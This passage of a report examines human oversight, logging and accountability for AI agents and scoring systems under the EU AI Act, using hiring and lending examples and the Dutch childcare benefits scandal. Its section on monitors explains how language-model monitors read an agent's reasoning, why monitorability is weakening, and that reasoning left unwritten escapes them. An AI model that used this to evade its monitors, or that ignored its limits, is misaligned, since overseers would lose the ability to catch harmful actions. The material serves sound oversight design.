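Requiring recruiters to approve every action takes the most time and gives them the least to judge, since most requests would be for routine steps such as opening an attachment. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It is doubtful that this satisfies even the letter, because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

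Setting limits by type of action lets the recruiter focus on the actions that directly affect applicants. The agent may read CVs and draft letters freely, needs approval to send a decision, and can never delete an application or contact a former employer. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes that the software pause before a high-risk action and show the reviewer the steps that led to it. The agent can work on other applications while one awaits review. The surrounding software has to enforce the limits, since a model may not follow an instruction that exists only in its prompt. Whoever sets the limits also has to foresee which actions are dangerous, because the software won't restrict a type of action that nobody thought of.

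The alert figures assume that 48 of the 48,000 actions are harmful, and that the monitor flags 36 of those and 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would then raise about 480 false alarms, or about 13 for every real one, and miss 12 harmful actions. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions.

Reviewing a sample afterwards is the best way to spot patterns, such as the rejection of nearly everyone with a foreign diploma. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists batch review among its methods. A recruiter could read each week's rejections together before they go out, though applicants would wait a few days longer.

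The same document recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. If a careful reviewer finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen decisions, the agent's true error rate is probably below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 decisions, three-quarters of the lender's yearly total. The results apply only to the model version tested, and approvals that recruiters gave without reading are not evidence of reliability. Rejections that no one reviews are automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, however reliable the agent is.

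### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

With agents, the alerts often come from another language model, which reads the agent's actions and, where possible, the text in which the agent plans them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, explains the method. This monitor can detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Many of the techniques are new, and their limits are poorly understood.

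UK AISI tests advanced models before their release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The institute had warned in May that this weakening was likely without effective intervention.

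A monitor that works well today may therefore work less well after the model company's next update, even if the lender changes nothing. A monitor that relies on written reasoning will miss anything the agent works out without writing it down. After every update, the lender should plant harmful actions in a test copy and count how many the monitor catches. If the share caught fell from 75% to 50%, the number of harmful actions that get through each year would double from 12 to 24. The limits on what the agent may do don't depend on what it writes, so the lender should rely on them, not the monitor, for any action the lender can't undo.

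## Keeping records that show who is answerable

Some mistakes will get past any limits, monitors or reviewers the lender uses, and the person harmed then needs to find out who made them. Suppose that on 10 January 2028 the lender turns down the woman whose credit file lists a stranger's missed payments. The system estimates a 38% chance of default, and a reviewer signs the refusal. In September another bank shows her the file, and she asks the lender what went wrong.

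### Tracing one refusal

To answer her, someone has to work back from the letter to the old loans.

| Record | What requires it | Who holds it | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's decision and reason | No express AI Act rule for credit scoring, but the lender needs it to prove human involvement under Article 22 GDPR | Lender | Whether anyone considered her file |
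| What the reviewer's screen showed | No express rule | Lender, if the software saves it | Whether the reviewer could have noticed a different address |
| Output: 38%, with a cut-off of 25% | Automatic logging (Article 12) | Lender, or the software company if it hosts the system | Whether the refusal followed the score |
| Input values and their source | Article 12 in general terms | Lender, with the bureau's own file behind it | Who supplied the two missed payments |
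| Model version | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Software company | Whether anyone tested that version before its release |
| Dataset version | Articles 10 and 11 | Software company | Whether the old loans included people like her |

The input record matters most here because it can help show whether the lender fetched the wrong file or the bureau mixed up two people, provided it includes the details that the lender's software used to search the bureau. If the log holds only "38%, refuse", the lender and the bureau can each blame the other.

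The record of what was on the screen can show whether the reviewer missed a visible difference between the two addresses or the software company's design hid it. Timestamps may show that the reviewer had under four minutes per file, which suggests that whoever set the staffing budget is answerable.

The lender also has to rerun the formula with no missed payments, which gives about 11%, to show that the wrong input caused the refusal. It needs the January version for this, since the formula may give a different figure after a spring update. At 50 kilobytes per application, storing these records for the lender's 60,000 applications takes only 3 gigabytes a year.

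### Documents, logs and the impact assessment

Under Article 11, the software company must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Besides the datasheets on training data, Annex IV requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, so an authority can ask a named person why the company released a version with a known weakness. Small and mid-sized companies may now use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the form must still demonstrate compliance.

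Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system both after sale and in operation at the deployer. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A stadium's face recognition system must therefore log who confirmed a match, but the article does not specifically require a lending system to log who refused a loan.

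The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, follows the same division. CEN-CENELEC's published contents list has a clause on "natural persons involved in review" only in the part on biometric systems. The draft is also written mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, so it is unlikely to tell the lender how to record a reviewer's reasons.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI share work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and handovers. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, when someone exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. Its hiring example is synthetic, so the proposal still needs testing in a busy office. But its main point applies to the woman's case, where even a perfect log of the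 software would leave out everything the reviewer did. The appliedAI Institute's practical guide, *Record Keeping*, also recommends logging the changes users make.

Anyone who can edit a log after a complaint can make the record look better than it was. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs among its checks for human oversight. One common method gives each entry a code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes the reviewer's reason from "score" to "income too low", the codes that follow no longer match.

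The fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27 records what the lender planned. Before first use, the lender must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be harmed and how, its human oversight arrangements, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Since the Omnibus, it may copy or cross-refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. That saves work, but the older document may contain little about staffing. If the lender promised a careful review of every refusal but budgeted for half a post, an authority can compare the promise with the budget.

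### When the complaint comes after six months

By September, the log of the January refusal may no longer exist. The text of Article 26 published by the European Commission requires the lender to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For credit, the period should be longer than six months. The lender can't compare scores with repayments, for example, if it deletes the scores before most borrowers have had time to default. Regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with their other financial services records, which may mean a longer period.

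The Act's retention periods also fit together badly. The software company must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A year after the refusal, an authority could therefore read a full account of how the company built the formula but find no record of what the formula did in this applicant's case.

The GDPR limits how long organisations may store personal data, so the lender cannot keep everything forever. It could keep logs of refusals for as long as applicants can sue under national law, replace names with codes, and keep logs of approvals for a shorter time after each loan ends. As soon as someone complains, it should stop deleting records of that case.

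### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give the explanation, even if the software company knows more.

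A useful letter would tell the woman that the bureau's file listed two late payments, that these raised her estimated risk from about 11% to 38%, that the limit is 25%, and that a reviewer confirmed the refusal. She would see the mistake at once, which she could not do if the letter said only that "our system assessed your financial situation". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The lender can write a letter this specific only if it still has the input values.

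Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right, so its practical effect may be limited, as a contribution published by AlgoSoc argues. For lenders this is probably true. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible account of how a company used their data in an automated decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, adds a right to human intervention and an explanation when a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means. Article 86 may matter more in hiring, where a person really makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.

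### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One mixed-up credit file would probably not qualify, but a system that refused most applicants from one ethnic group would be much more likely to.

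The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* lists reporting deadlines of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for widespread infringements and disruptions of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The software company would have to save a copy of the faulty formula before retraining it.

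Sources disagree on when this duty starts. The Future of Life Institute's page gives 2 August 2026, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The Omnibus postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Articles 73 and 86. The later date makes more sense, because until then no system is officially high-risk and so providers have no incidents they must report, though the text could have been clearer.

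### Who can check, and what a breach costs

| Who | Access to records | What it can do for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (for a bank, normally the financial supervisor) | Documentation, datasets and logs, and source code under stricter conditions | Order the companies to correct or withdraw the system, but not to grant her a loan |
| Data protection authority | Personal data and any information it needs from the lender or bureau | Order them to correct her data or answer her request for access |
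| Equality body | AI Act records, through the market surveillance authority | Support a discrimination complaint, as far as national law allows |
| Court | Evidence from the parties, under national rules | Award compensation |

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains. The authority takes complaints into account in its work but doesn't have to rule on each one. Since July 2026, equality bodies have requested records from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. This spares companies several similar requests, but equality bodies now depend on how fast the authority works.

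Providers that fail to meet their documentation and logging duties, and deployers that fail to keep logs, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. National law sets the penalties for not reporting an incident or not explaining a decision, as it does for breaches of Article 27. Member states also decide to what extent public bodies can be fined.

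The rules are stricter for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, such as a model company that sells its own hiring tool. The AI Office supervises most of these providers directly. It can apply the 3% fine to a breach of any provision and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If the lender buys such a tool, the AI Office checks the model company and a national authority checks the lender, so one rejected applicant's records may be part of two separate investigations.

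Data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaches such as keeping inaccurate personal data. Their power to order a correction is more useful to the woman.

### What the new product liability rules change

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), helps people physically injured by an AI system. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

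If an automatic insulin pump gives a patient an overdose and the patient shows that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the pump was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose it, or if the patient shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

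The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The pump's logs may be at the hospital, which is not the defendant, or the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted them. Patients have three years to sue from the day they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and normally lose the right after ten years. A log kept for six months would be deleted long before either limit, so the patient would have to rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases.

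The woman can't use the directive because it compensates only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, not a refused loan. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in other claims for damages, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that it has no successor. The woman could still claim compensation under the GDPR or national law.

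In discrimination cases, missing records can count against the organisation that should have kept them. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if an employer's pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents childcare benefit in advance. From 2013 it used a risk model that learned from past applications and scored new ones, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. It also reports that the officials who checked the files got no information about why the model had flagged them. Neither officials nor parents could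 therefore tell whether a flag came from an implausible number of childcare hours or from the applicant's nationality.

After a flag, the authority often stopped payments while it investigated. Under its "all or nothing" reading of the law, a parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove the last €500 of their own contribution could owe the full €12,000. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

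An anti-fraud team, not the model, selected some of the victims. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they used a particular childminding agency in Eindhoven, without evidence against each family. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017. In March that year an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, had already advised that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020. When parents asked for their files in 2019, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

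The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities placed in care between 2015 and 2020, though the figure can't show how many of these placements the scandal caused.

A parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. In July 2020, the data protection authority had concluded that the use of nationality in the risk model was discriminatory. The data protection authority also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. The people who needed to know the reason for a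 flag never received it.

The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and formed the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for a separate fraud blacklist. Both fines went to the treasury, so the money stayed within the state. The state promised each affected parent at least €30,000.

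Amnesty focuses on the algorithm's discrimination, while the parliamentary committee concentrated on the harsh law and the pursuit of whole groups. The two accounts are compatible, because the model influenced who came under the harsh rules, though it reclaimed no money itself. If non-Dutch parents were twice as likely to be checked, they were also about twice as likely to be ruined over a small gap in their paperwork, even if officials then treated everyone alike. Under the AI Act, a log of each score would not have been enough to reveal this. Officials would also have needed the main reasons for each flag, and someone would have had to compare flags by nationality.

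### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One case in Elish's 2019 paper is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping. The operators believed the valve was shut because a light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close it, whether or not it had closed. Elish argues that much of the blame still fell on them. The light showed only that the command had been sent, but the operators needed to know its result. Similarly, a log entry reading "reviewer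 approved" records a click but not whether the reviewer had the means to check.

A later case shows that the nearest person can also be partly at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. A camera pointed at the safety driver showed her looking down shortly before the crash, and American accident investigators found that she had been distracted by her phone. They also found that the software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. The company's decisions left no evidence as vivid as the video of the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

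The lender risks the same imbalance if its system stores the reviewer's name beside every refusal but nobody records who set the cut-off, who agreed to staff 12,000 reviews with half a post, or who accepted a formula tested on hardly any self-employed borrowers. The record of each of those decisions also needs a name, a date and a reason. Assigning them all to a committee would create the opposite problem, because an applicant or a court might find no individual to hold responsible.

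Records about reviewers can also make oversight worse, as seems to have happened in the Polish job centres, where the system logged every correction. The lender should therefore log acceptances in as much detail as overrides, so that agreeing with the score is no safer for reviewers than disagreeing. Reviewers should be able to see their own records and add a note when they lack time or information. If the woman's reviewer had written "no time to check address" on 10 January, the lender would struggle to blame the reviewer in September.
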